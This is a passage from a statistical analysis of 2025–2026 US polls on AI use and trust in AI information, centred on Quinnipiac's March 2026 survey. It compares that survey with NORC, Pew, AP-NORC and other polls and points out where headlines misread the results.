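The surveys could easily have missed a change of that size. If high trust had really fallen by 4 points, two samples like these would have shown a change beyond the margin only a little more than half the time. The true change would have had to be about 5 points to give a four-in-five chance of detecting it (both figures are calculated). The data therefore support saying that no change in trust was detected, but not that trust did not change. The Quinnipiac University Poll's own phrase, "largely unchanged", is cautious enough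 to fit the data.

These samples would still have clearly shown a 14-point rise in trust, equal to the rise in research use. They did detect increases in expected harm and worry about jobs, and a rise from 37% to 47% in the share who believe that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests. Among adults as a whole, any change in trust was smaller than each of these shifts. Trust could also have changed among users and non-users separately while the total stayed level.

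Detecting a 2-point change would take about 5,000 interviews in each survey (calculated), more than three times as many as Quinnipiac conducted. A difference of a point or two from one year to the next will therefore rarely be worth a headline.

### Headlines that turned a flat line into a fall

TechCrunch's article on the March results, which Business Ghana republished, had a headline to the effect that fewer Americans trusted what AI tells them as more of them adopted it. The article reports that 76% have low trust and that people "continue to lack trust", but it gives no trust figure from 2025, so readers could not tell from it that high trust had fallen by only one point.

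The same article contains two small errors that checking the release would have caught. It reports that two-thirds of respondents want more transparency from businesses and more regulation from the government, but the figures were 76% and 74%. It also attributes its closing quotation to Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, while the release attributes it to Jaiswal.

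The Decoder's headline was about declining trust, and the article's opening summary went further, saying skepticism was "growing even faster" than use of AI. No reading of the numbers supports this. Low trust rose by 1 point, with a margin of error of 3.9 points (calculated), while use of AI for research rose by 14. Even if skepticism means expecting more harm than good, it grew by 11 points, which is still less than research use.

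The release may have contributed to the mistake. Its headline, that AI use is increasing "while views on it sour", is accurate for expected harm and for jobs. But a hurried journalist could easily take "views" to include trust, particularly as Jaiswal's remark about use and trust comes right after the trust figures. Bloomberg Law avoided the problem by putting expected harm, which had clearly worsened, in its headline.

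A headline can still report low trust without implying an unsupported trend in trust: "More Americans have used AI for research, but most doubt what it tells them."

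## Working out how many users have low trust

The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll release doesn't break down trust by AI use, so the 51% who had used AI for research and the 76% with low trust could be partly different people. If most of the 76% avoided AI, Jaiswal's "contradiction" would largely disappear, because they would be avoiding a source they distrust.

### The smallest possible overlap

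The totals alone set a minimum. Picture 100 adults who match the poll exactly. Only 24 of them do not have low trust. Even if all 24 have researched with AI, that leaves 27 of the 51 research users, and those 27 must have low trust. The general rule is

minimum overlap = first share + second share − 100%

which here gives 51 + 76 − 100 = 27% of adults. Since 27 is 53% of 51, at least 53% of research users have low trust, whatever the missing table would show (calculated). The totals set no useful maximum, because all 51 could belong to the 76.

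A broader definition of use gives a higher minimum. In the same survey, 69% of adults named at least one activity they had used AI for. So at least 45% of adults have used AI and have low trust, which is at least 65% of users (calculated).

These minimums are certain for the people interviewed, but the figures behind them have margins of error. If the true shares were at the bottom of their ranges, 47.7% for research use and about 73% for low trust, the minimum would drop to 44% of research users (calculated). The real overlap is almost certainly well above the minimum, because the minimum would require every adult without low trust, including those who declined to answer the trust question, to be a research user.

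Multiplying 51% by 76% gives an estimated overlap of 39% of adults. This assumes that research users trust AI exactly as much as everyone else, which the 2025 survey gives good reason to doubt.

### The 2025 breakdown

In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll did break down trust by how often people used AI tools. The high-trust column and the last column are calculated.

| Use of AI tools, 2025 | Share of adults | High trust | "Only some of the time" | "Hardly ever" | Low-trust people in this group, as a share of all adults |
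|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 16% | 43% | 48% | 7% | 8.8% |
| Sometimes | 25% | 23% | 61% | 13% | 18.5% |
| Rarely | 26% | 21% | 55% | 22% | 20.0% |
| Never | 33% | 11% | 42% | 42% | 27.7% |

The last column is each group's size multiplied by its share with low trust. The first three rows add up to about 47% of all adults, who were users with low trust. Another 28% had never used AI and had low trust. Together they make 75%, which matches the published total for that year. The calculated share of users with low trust is 71%.

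Most users therefore had low trust, but the heaviest users trusted AI information much more than people who never used it.

Low trust was also milder among users than among people who had never used AI tools. Never-users were a third of adults but 58% of those who answered "hardly ever". Only 15% of users gave that answer, while 56% chose "only some of the time" (all figures calculated).

Trust did not rise steadily with use. If each group's share of the interviews matched its share of the population, the 20-point gap in high trust between the top two rows has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 10-point gap between the bottom two has a margin of about 6. The 2-point gap in the middle could easily be due to chance. Among very frequent users, 55% had low trust, with a margin of about 8 points, so the survey cannot establish that a majority of them did (all calculated).

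### From all users to research users

The 2025 tables don't show trust by activity, but they show that 74% of very frequent users had researched with AI, compared with 56% of those who used it sometimes and 46% of rare users. If people who researched with AI trusted it as much as those who used it equally often but not for research, then 69% of research users had low trust in 2025 (calculated).

That estimate may be a little high, since people who already believe AI information are more likely to seek it out. Applying the minimum rule within each frequency group doesn't require the assumption. It shows that at least 48% of research users had low trust in 2025, compared with at least 32% when using only that year's totals (both figures are calculated).

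If the 69% still held in March 2026, about 35% of adults had researched with AI and had low trust in it (calculated). If we assume only that research users trust AI at least as much as other adults do, between 53% and 76% of them had low trust. The upper limit is the share for all adults. For people who have used AI for any of the listed activities, the range is 65% to 76%.

The March survey supports the statement that most Americans who have researched with AI have low trust in what it tells them. It would be misleading to say that three-quarters of AI users don't trust it, because that figure is for all adults, and users are probably more trusting.

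### The NORC survey

A second survey found the same link between use and trust with a different method. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 adults from its standing panel, AmeriSpeak, between November 7 and 9, 2025. According to the AP-NORC Center's *Survey Methodology* (2026), NORC recruits the panel by picking households at random from a national list and contacting them by mail, email, telephone or in person, so people cannot sign themselves up. The November survey's margin of error should be about 4.1 points, the margin for an AmeriSpeak survey with 1,096 interviews that NORC ran a month earlier.

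NORC had asked about AI use twice before, in April (1,245 adults) and August (1,121). The share who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April to 19% in August and 21% in November, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 42% and 38%. (The April figure for daily use is 14% in the report's chart and 15% in its text.) Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November. Most of the growth came before August, and NORC describes use as steady after that.

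Only the November survey included a question about trust, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" 5% answered a lot, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% not at all. NORC combined the first two answers because so few people had chosen "a lot".

| Personal use of AI, November 2025 | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 2% |
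| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 1% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 43% |

The largest step, 36 points, is between people who never use AI and people who use it occasionally. The 7-point difference between weekly and daily users could be due to chance in groups of this size.

About 68% of users in the NORC survey had some or a lot of trust (calculated), while in April 2025 about 71% of Quinnipiac's users had low trust. Both results can be true, because a person who thinks AI is reliable on some subjects could tell NORC that they have "some" trust and count as trusting, then tell Quinnipiac that they can trust AI "only some of the time" and count as having low trust. Whether most users count as trusting AI therefore depends on how a pollster classifies the many people with moderate views. Heavier users trust AI more in both surveys, so that finding doesn't depend on the classification.

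The link appears to have persisted into 2026. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from late May. When asked to choose, 24% of adults trusted AI more than Congress and 45% trusted Congress more, but daily AI users were almost evenly split. Of the 18% of adults who used AI several times a day, 58% had acted on its advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. This is partly because people who ask more questions have more chances to skip a check, and a third of the public had never used a chatbot. The network presented the results at its awards gala, whose sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft.

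### Does using AI build trust?

NORC concluded from its table that trust and use "reinforce one another", with familiarity building confidence and lack of exposure deepening skepticism. The table fits that account, but it would look the same if using AI had no effect on trust and trusting people were quicker to start using it, or if something else raised both trust and use. In NORC's data, for example, people with higher incomes trusted AI more, and people with more education both used and trusted it more.

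Statistical controls can account for some of those outside causes. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) used them on an earlier Pew survey to test whether views of AI varied with use of generative AI after allowing for age, gender, race, education, income, location and political ideology. But controls cannot show whether the use or the views came first, so the study describes its analysis as non-causal.

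Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots, if their own explanations are right. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a reason for 76% of them and a major reason for 45%. About 23% of all adults therefore avoid chatbots largely because they doubt the answers (calculated). Lack of interest was a major reason for more of the non-users, 60%, and some who named distrust may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons. Still, their answers are direct evidence that low trust can lead people to avoid chatbots, a possibility that NORC's wording leaves out.

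To show that use changes trust, researchers need to measure the same people's trust more than once. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) separates initial trust, which people form before or soon after they begin using a system, from trust built through repeated use. It notes that most studies of technology adoption measure trust only once. A few recent studies have measured it more than once, with mixed results.

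Using a chatbot seems to increase trust in it early on. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their general trust in automation at 3.57 on average before the study and their trust in a particular chatbot at 3.85 after using it. The researchers attributed the 0.28-point difference to the interaction, but it could equally mean that people trust a chatbot that has just helped them more than they trust automation in general. *Tailored to you* (2026) avoided that problem by asking about the same chatbot over successive sessions. Participants in every version of the experiment came to see it as more competent and useful. However, seeing a chatbot as competent and useful is not quite the same as trusting its information, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot to show what would have happened anyway.

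Longer use seems less likely to raise trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. After first using it, 49% reported more trust and 17% less. After extended use, 39% reported more and 37% less. Programmers find out quickly when code fails to run, but people who ask a chatbot about history may never discover its mistakes. Trust might therefore hold up better among ordinary users, though with less justification.

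Larger panels exist, but they weren't designed to answer this question. In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed US employees three times. They found that trust based on weighing costs and benefits led to trust in the technology's competence, which led to emotional trust, and that influence also ran in the opposite direction. This shows that kinds of trust can reinforce one another, whereas NORC's claim is about trust and use. In *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, Zhang (2026) measured both trust and use among 524 Chinese university students in four surveys from June 2024 to December 2025, but the study focuses on how students come to depend on AI, and their path may differ from that of US adults.

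The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most promising American data. It interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It asked how often they used AI both times, so its data could show whether people who started using AI more also came to view it more favorably. The published tables don't include that comparison, and the survey has no question about trust in AI information. The closest question, asked only in the summer, was about AI's future impact on the accuracy of news and information online. Among heavy users, 19% expected a positive impact, compared with 7% of non-users, but 49% of heavy users expected a negative one.

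The evidence that distrust keeps people from using AI is at least as good as the evidence that use builds trust, and both probably happen. But the trust gains in *From Fixed to Flexible* and the Copilot study look modest compared with the 60-point gap between NORC's daily users and never-users, so much of that gap probably existed before people started using AI.

### Why total trust can stay flat while use rises

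If users trust AI more than never-users, a rise in use might be expected to push up trust overall. It does, but by very little. The expected change is

change in high trust = change in the share of users × gap in high trust between users and never-users

In April 2025, 27% of users and 11% of never-users had high trust. The share of users, counting everyone except never-users, rose from 67% to 73% by March 2026. If these additional users had high trust at the same rate as users in 2025, the 16-point difference would add 0.06 × 16, or about 1 point, to high trust among all adults (calculated). The poll was very unlikely to detect this increase because the margin of error for the change in high trust was 3.7 points.

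The result hardly depends on how many people took up AI. If the share of users had risen by 14 points, as research use did, high trust would have risen by only 2.2 points. Use would have to rise by 23 points in a year for high trust to rise by as much as the margin of error. The 2.2-point and 23-point figures are calculated.

The calculation also assumes that newcomers become as trusting as existing users. If they instead kept the outlook of never-users, total trust would not change. High trust among users would fall from 27% to about 26% (calculated) because the newcomers are more doubtful, even though nobody had changed their mind. The poll is not precise enough to distinguish a 1-point rise from no rise, so the flat trend doesn't show whether use builds trust and is not evidence for or against NORC's suggestion.

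More frequent use by existing users could matter more than the arrival of new ones. In 2025, the share with high trust was 22 points higher among very frequent users than among rare users. If a tenth of adults had moved from rare to very frequent use and adopted the views of very frequent users, the share of adults with high trust would have risen by another 2.2 points (calculated). The 2026 questionnaire dropped the frequency question, so there is no way to check how many people made that move.

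A steady overall figure can also hide large changes that cancel out. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes national surveys in which the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The samples came from an online market research company and were not random, so the exact figures deserve less weight than Quinnipiac's.

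Trust did not change in a similar way in Quinnipiac's surveys. The share of people with high trust went from 21% to 19% among Republicans and from 18% to 20% among Democrats (calculated), and chance could easily explain both changes. One likely reason is that questions about acting in the public interest, like questions about trust in government, involve motives as well as accuracy.

### Differences between groups in 2026

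There is no table of trust by use for 2026, so the closest substitute is to check whether the groups that use AI more for research also trust it more. The figures for high trust are calculated.

| Group, March 2026 | Researched with AI | High trust | "Hardly ever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1997–2008 | 63% | 26% | 25% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 52% | 25% | 26% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 57% | 21% | 23% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 41% | 15% | 33% |
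| Born 1928–1945 | 18% | 6% | 39% |
| Income under $50,000 | 42% | 18% | 36% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |
| Over $200,000 | 72% | 32% | 17% |
| Four-year degree | 60% | 22% | 19% |
| No degree | 46% | 19% | 32% |
| Men | 53% | 24% | 27% |
| Women | 49% | 17% | 27% |

Age fits the expected pattern best. The youngest adults were the most likely to have used AI for research and had the highest trust, while the oldest were lowest on both. Even in the youngest group, 72% (calculated) had low trust, so the national figure isn't due only to older people who avoid the technology.

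NORC found less trust among people aged 30 to 44 (42% had some or a lot) than among younger people or those aged 45 to 59 (55% each). Its report suggests that this generation is wary because it has seen technology bubbles burst. But Quinnipiac's closest group, born from 1981 to 1996, was about as trusting as the youngest adults, so the dip in NORC's results may not reflect a real generational difference.

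Education affects whether people have at least some trust more than whether they have a lot. This explains why NORC, which groups "some" trust with "a lot", found a wide gap, with 61% of graduates and 41% of people with no education beyond high school in that group. Quinnipiac groups "some" trust with the lower answers.

Differences in AI use can't explain the trust gap between men and women. NORC's report links women's lower trust to their lower use of AI, but in Quinnipiac's survey nearly equal shares of men (26%) and women (28%) had never used it. At the 2025 rates, a 2-point difference in never-users would produce a trust gap of about 0.3 points, while the actual gap in high trust was 7 points (both gaps are calculated).

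The clearest exception is by income. People in households earning $100,000 to $200,000 were about as likely to have researched with AI as those in the band below, but only 14% had high trust, compared with 25%. By the minimum rule, at least 68% of the research users in these households had low trust (calculated). This exception is new, as high trust in 2025 was 21% in this band and 19% in the one below (calculated). It may be due to chance, since a table with this many groups is likely to contain one or two odd results.

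Results for the smallest groups should be read with the most caution. The Quinnipiac University Poll provides margins of error for subgroups only on request. If people born before 1946 made up 5% of the sample, there were about 70 of them, and a figure near 50% would have a margin of about 15 points (calculated). Gottfried and colleagues had a much larger sample of 5,119 and an overall margin of 1.6 points, but the margin for their 723 adults under 30 was 4.3 points.

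The last comparison, how much people feel they know about AI, changed the most. In 2025, people who felt they knew more about AI were more likely to have used it. Of those who felt they knew a great deal, 18% had never used AI tools, compared with 61% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The figures for high trust are calculated.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | High trust, April 2025 | High trust, March 2026 |
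|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 39% | 25% |
| A good amount | 28% | 26% |
| Just some | 16% | 19% |
| Hardly anything | 7% | 12% |

The 14-point fall in the top row is larger than its calculated margin of error of about 12 points. With so many comparisons, it could still be a false positive. The group's makeup may also have changed since the year before. In 2026, half of this group was very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of people who felt they knew hardly anything about it, so the group now includes many critics as well as enthusiasts.

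People can also feel well informed about AI without knowing more about it than others do. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users averaged 49% correct and all adults averaged 48%.

If the fall is real, the 2025 breakdown may be a poor guide to 2026. Users may have become less trusting and never-users slightly more trusting, which would leave the total flat. The share of users with low trust would then be closer to the 76% for all adults than to the 71% for users in 2025.

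## Comparing the result with other polls

Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, US pollsters published figures for trust in AI ranging from 7% to 50% of adults, and figures for use ranging from 11% to more than 80%. The pollsters surveyed different people at different times and defined "use" and "trust" differently. Changes in opinion explain very little of the spread. Other polls' figures can be compared with Quinnipiac's only if the polls match on who was asked, when, and how the terms were defined.

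### Who, when and how

Quinnipiac's 51% is a share of all adults, whereas Gallup's much-quoted figures cover only people with jobs. In *How Americans are using AI at work*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) reported that 12% of workers in Gallup's autumn 2025 survey, which covered at least 22,000 workers, used AI daily in their job. A few months later, Pew found that 24% of all adults used chatbots daily. Both figures can be right because Gallup's excludes retired people and workers' use of AI at home.

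USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* describes a Census Bureau survey in which 57% of respondents said that they or someone else in their household had used AI in the past two months. That figure can include people who have never used AI themselves. The bureau released the data in April 2026, just after Quinnipiac's poll came out, but had collected the answers in June 2025. The survey's other results, that 35% used AI to search for information and 14% trusted that information, are therefore better compared with Quinnipiac's 2025 survey.

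Most pollsters now interview online rather than by phone. Some, including NORC and Pew, recruit their panels at random, while others use volunteers, who presumably use AI more than average. The University of Iowa's Hawkeye Poll used a commercial web panel for *Americans’ Uses of Artificial Intelligence in the Digital Age* (2026). It surveyed 1,002 adults in November 2025, and 22% had not used AI in the previous year. In a NORC poll the same month, 38% said they never used it. But NORC asked about use in personal life, so its never-users include people who use AI only at work. The difference in panels may therefore not be the main reason for the gap.

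A polling series can also change its method while keeping its name. *Polling on AI usage* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a poll of 5,660 adults at the end of 2025. Of these, 3,382 had used an AI service in the past week, which is 60% before weighting (calculated). By early March 2026 the figure was 50%, according to *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) by the polling company Ipsos. Epoch AI had switched from Blue Rose Research to Ipsos between the two polls, so the drop does not mean that AI use collapsed over the winter. Blue Rose Research weighted its online sample to represent registered voters, while Ipsos has a randomly recruited panel and weights to all adults.

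Epoch AI changed its questions again in October 2026, when it started a monthly tracker. Its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that the new wording may affect comparisons with its March and July polls. The October survey listed an invented AI service to catch people clicking without reading. None of the 2,015 respondents chose it, which is reassuring about online panels like this one.

Margins of error are also comparable only if they are calculated the same way. The graphs for Epoch AI's March survey show ranges at 90% confidence, which are about 16% narrower than ranges at the usual 95% (calculated). Ipsos (2026) gives a 95% margin of 2.2 points for the same survey. A simple random sample of 2,021 people would have the same margin (calculated), so the Ipsos figure apparently leaves out the design effect.

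### What counts as use

In May 2026, 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026). Two months earlier, Epoch AI's figure for past-week use was 50%. Use is unlikely to have grown by 15 points in two months, since Quinnipiac recorded a 14-point rise in research use over eleven months. Part of the gap may come from a follow-up question in the Epoch AI survey. Epoch AI asked people who said they had used Gemini, Copilot or another service also built into other products how they had reached it, so someone who had only seen a Gemini summary above search results could be left out of the count.

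YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* in February, found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. The poll therefore supports both "Most Americans have used AI" and "Few Americans use AI regularly" as headlines, though they give different impressions.

Poll results also depend on which uses of AI the question covers. A 2026 press release from AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and NORC, said that daily use of AI chatbots had nearly doubled, from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. But the full results, in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), show that the question was about getting information on the government, so the 11% doesn't measure all daily use. Pew's figure for that is more than twice as high.

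ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) misreported two results from Pew Research Center. It said that 42% "of adults who used chatbots" searched for information with them, but in Pew's tables 42% is the share of all adults, and the share among chatbot users is 86%. It also reported that 49% "have used" chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew asked "have you ever used" in 2024 but the narrower "do you ever use" in 2026, so the share who have ever used one probably rose by more than 16 points.

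That 42% is also the best outside check on Quinnipiac's 51%, since the surveys were a month apart and asked about nearly the same activity. Quinnipiac asked about any AI tool and any past occasion, so its figure should be higher, and a 9-point gap is believable.

A third poll, AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), fits less well. It found that 60% had used AI to search for information by July 2025, compared with the 37% Quinnipiac had found three months earlier. AP-NORC's figures were higher for other activities too, including 16% for companionship, compared with 5% in Quinnipiac's 2026 survey and 4% in Pew's. Reluctance to tell a phone interviewer about such use can't fully explain the difference, because Pew interviews mostly online. The AP-NORC result makes it less certain that Quinnipiac's low figure for companionship is right. Combining two pollsters' numbers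 into a trend can also mislead, since going from AP-NORC's 60% in July 2025 to Quinnipiac's 51% in March 2026 would suggest that use fell during a period when it was rising.

The safest comparison is between one pollster's results on the same question at different times. Navigator Research, a polling group that also publishes guidance on political messaging, found that 49% of Americans used AI at least weekly in December 2025 (*Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It*, 2026). By October 2026 the share was 56% (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

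### The surveys side by side

The table lists US surveys in order of date. A dash marks a detail or result that the published summary does not give.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | Method | Use of AI | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, from O’Brien and Sanders | Autumn 2025 | Over 22,000 workers | – | Nearly half at least a few times a year at work, 12% daily | – |
| NORC | Nov. 7–9, 2025 | 1,090 | Random panel | 21% daily, 38% never (personal life) | 50% some or a lot |
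| Hawkeye Poll | Nov. 14–20, 2025 | 1,002 | Web panel | 22% not in the past year | – |
| Epoch AI | Nov. 25–Dec. 3, 2025 | 5,660 | Online | 60% in the past week (calculated, unweighted) | – |
| Navigator Research | Dec. 2025 | – | – | 77% use it, 49% weekly | – |
| YouGov | Feb. 13–16, 2026 | – | Online panel | 63% ever, 23% regularly | 35% a fair amount or a great deal |
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 | Random panel | 49% use chatbots, 24% daily | – |
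| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–Mar. 20, 2026 | 1,330 | Random panel | 22% almost daily, 16% not in the past month | – |
| Epoch AI | Early Mar. 2026 | 2,021 | Random panel | 50% in the past week | – |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Mar. 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 | Random phone numbers | 51% ever for research, 27% never used | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| SSRS | May 2026 | – | – | 65% in the past week | – |
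| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 | Random panel | 16% almost daily, 21% not in the past month | – |
| Rutgers | July 5–Aug. 1, 2026 | 5,154 | Online, not random | 72% ever, 27% daily | 46% confident that AI acts in the public interest |
| AP-NORC | July 29–Aug. 10, 2026 | 1,036 | Random panel | 11% daily for information about the government | 50% at least somewhat confident in AI information (calculated) |
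| Navigator Research | Oct. 1–5, 2026 | – | – | 56% weekly, 22% never | – |

Four of these surveys measured both general use and trust, and each found that more people used AI than trusted it, so Quinnipiac's basic finding is not unique to its poll. The size of the gap varied, from 12 points in NORC's survey to 26 in the Rutgers survey, 28 in YouGov's and 48 in Quinnipiac's, where everyone who named at least one activity is counted as a user (all calculated). Jaiswal's "contradiction" looks four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll as in NORC's, but the shares of users in the two polls were only 7 points apart (calculated), so nearly all of the difference comes from the trust figures.

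### How wording sets the level of trust

AP-NORC's summer survey shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers, because the same 1,036 people answered every question. Half were at least somewhat confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, but only 16% thought that results from AI chat programs were always or often factual. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government was 7%, the lowest for any of the 15 sources listed.

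The next table separates the middle answer to each question from the answers above and below it.

| Question | Top answers | Middle answer | Bottom answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: how much of the time you can trust AI information | 21% | 49% "only some of the time" | 27% |
| NORC: how much you trust AI information | 5% | 45% "some" | 50% |
| AP-NORC: how confident you are that AI information is reliable and factual | 9% | 41% "somewhat confident" | 49% |
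| AP-NORC: how often AI chat results are factual | 16% | 43% "sometimes" | 41% |
| AP-NORC: how much you trust chatbots for information about the government | 7% | 22% "a moderate amount" | 71% |
| YouGov: how much you trust AI | 35% | none | 58% |

In the first four rows, between 41% and 49% of adults chose the middle answer, so the headline figure depends on how the pollster classifies them. Quinnipiac counts "only some of the time" as low trust and reports 21% of adults as trusting, while NORC counts "some" as trust and reports 50%.

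Quinnipiac's poll shows more trust than NORC's when the middle answer is treated the same way in both, despite its gloomier headline. If that answer counts as trust, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents trust AI information and 50% of NORC's do. If it counts as low trust, the figures are 21% and 5% (calculated). This doesn't prove that Quinnipiac's respondents were more trusting, since "a lot" is a harder standard to meet than "most of the time". But it does mean that the 21% and the 50% aren't evidence that Americans' trust differed between the two surveys.

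YouGov's question had no middle option, so people with moderate views had to choose between trusting AI "a fair amount" and "not much". The share who chose a trusting answer, 35%, falls between Quinnipiac's and NORC's.

Results also depend on what people are asked to trust. YouGov asked about AI itself and found Republicans more trusting than Democrats. A month later, Quinnipiac asked about the information AI generates and found almost no difference between the parties. That fits the idea that people asked about AI in general also draw on their views of who runs it and whom it serves. People express little trust in the companies when asked about them directly. In a June 2026 CNN poll cited by ABC News, 69% trusted AI developers only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.

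AP-NORC's question about how often chat results are factual comes closest to Quinnipiac's wording, because people answer both with a frequency. The results are also close, at 16% for AP-NORC and 21% for Quinnipiac. AP-NORC asked the same question about other sources, and only 18% thought that media reporting was always or often factual, while 10% thought so of policymakers' decisions. More people thought that AI chat results were rarely or never factual (41%) than thought so of the media (34%), so AI has a worse reputation, but the gap is smaller than a figure like 76% alone might suggest.

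### The Rutgers survey

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by Rutgers researchers, is the largest of the surveys that measured both use and trust. The market research company PureSpectrum recruited the survey's 5,154 respondents online to fill quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers by several other characteristics, including education and internet use. Weighting by internet use should correct some of the bias toward heavy internet users, but the respondents still aren't a random sample because they volunteered.

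Since late 2024, the share of people who have ever used AI has risen from 50% to 72%, personal use from 45% to 68%, and work use among employed adults from 32% to 44%. Among employed adults, 31% said their job required them to use AI. If all of them do use it, they make up about 70% of the people who use AI at work (calculated).

Confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% over the same period, but which party was more confident changed. Majorities of both parties favor strict regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in support.

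The survey's respondents were asked who should decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and about half (45% to 54%) would not allow it any part. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more willing to have AI involved in reading medical scans, with only 14% wanting a human alone. But Quinnipiac had told them to assume that the AI was more accurate, and a scan reading is advice to a patient, whereas a parole ruling is a decision about someone's freedom.

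Daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI (48%) as adults overall (50%). In NORC's survey, however, daily users were four times as likely as people who never use AI to have some or a lot of trust in AI information. Daily use seems to go with more trust in AI information, but not with less worry about the technology. Anger also grew, from 19% of adults in late 2024 to 30%.

Respondents averaged 48% on the survey's 12-statement knowledge quiz. Guessing would average 50%, so they did no better than chance unless the quiz let people say they didn't know. Meanwhile, the share who said they understood the basics of how AI works had risen from 50% to 59%. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, concluded that use appears to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Daily users scored only one point higher than everyone else, which supports her conclusion about knowledge.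 Her conclusion about confidence is less certain, because people who feel they understand AI may be quicker to use it every day.

### Since March 2026

Quinnipiac's newest AI poll, from September 2026, shows that expectations of harm stopped rising. In that poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, and 34% expected more good both times. The poll helps little with comparing use or trust in information, because neither is among its headline findings. Worry about the speed of development was also steady. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported almost the same result from an AP-NORC poll in October.

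The evidence on use is mixed. Navigator found a 7-point rise in weekly use between December and October, but some or all of it may have come before March. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the only one that repeated its question entirely within 2026, use fell. Between late winter and early summer, the share of adults who used AI almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes exceed their calculated margin of error of about 3.8 points, which is probably overstated because most respondents answered both times.

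Summer holidays may be part of the reason. Almost-daily use fell most among adults under 30, from 25% to 14%, and many of them would have been out of class by the second survey. But it also fell from 17% to 11% among people aged 65 and over. Perhaps some people had grown tired of AI, or had become stricter about what they counted as using it. One panel over four months isn't enough to conclude that AI use has peaked, but it is a good reason not to assume that Quinnipiac's 51% has kept rising since March.

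Trust in information from AI may have risen, though perhaps not since March. In AP-NORC's surveys, 61% of adults were not very or not at all confident in it in 2023, 64% in 2024, and 49% in 2026. If both of the later surveys had the 2026 margin of 4.1 points, the margin for the 15-point drop is about 6 points (calculated), so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. Most of the change was from little confidence to some, since the share who were extremely or very confident rose only from 5% to 9%.

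This seems to contradict Quinnipiac's flat result. If the rise had been even over AP-NORC's two years, it would have added about 7 points in the eleven months between Quinnipiac's surveys (calculated), yet the share answering "hardly ever" rose 3 points instead of falling. Most of the rise may have come before April 2025 or after March 2026. NORC's survey is slight evidence for the earlier date, because half of its respondents already had some or a lot of trust by November 2025, although its question was different. Quinnipiac's scale may also have missed the change, since someone who went from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" could have answered "only some of the time" in both years.

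People became more pessimistic about AI even as their confidence in the information grew. The share of adults who told AP-NORC that AI would do more to hurt society than to help it rose from 44% in September 2025 to 52% in the summer of 2026.

Some recent polls have found warmer views of AI. According to Navigator Research, 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the 4-point rise in favorable views would be within the margin of error for a change between polls, but the 6-point drop in unfavorable views would be outside it (calculated without a design effect, which would widen the margin). The shift also looks more like a recovery than a new mood, since net favorability among Republicans was +17 points in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October.

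The results of an August Harris Poll look even more positive. *Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026), an article on the regional news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that 48% of respondents were positive about AI and 26% were negative. But another 25% were neutral, whereas only 7% of Navigator's September respondents gave neither a favorable nor an unfavorable view (calculated). Apparently, many people who call themselves neutral when that option is offered would say "unfavorable" if they had to choose. The article also describes the Harris respondents as regular users who remained cautious about AI's advice and accuracy.

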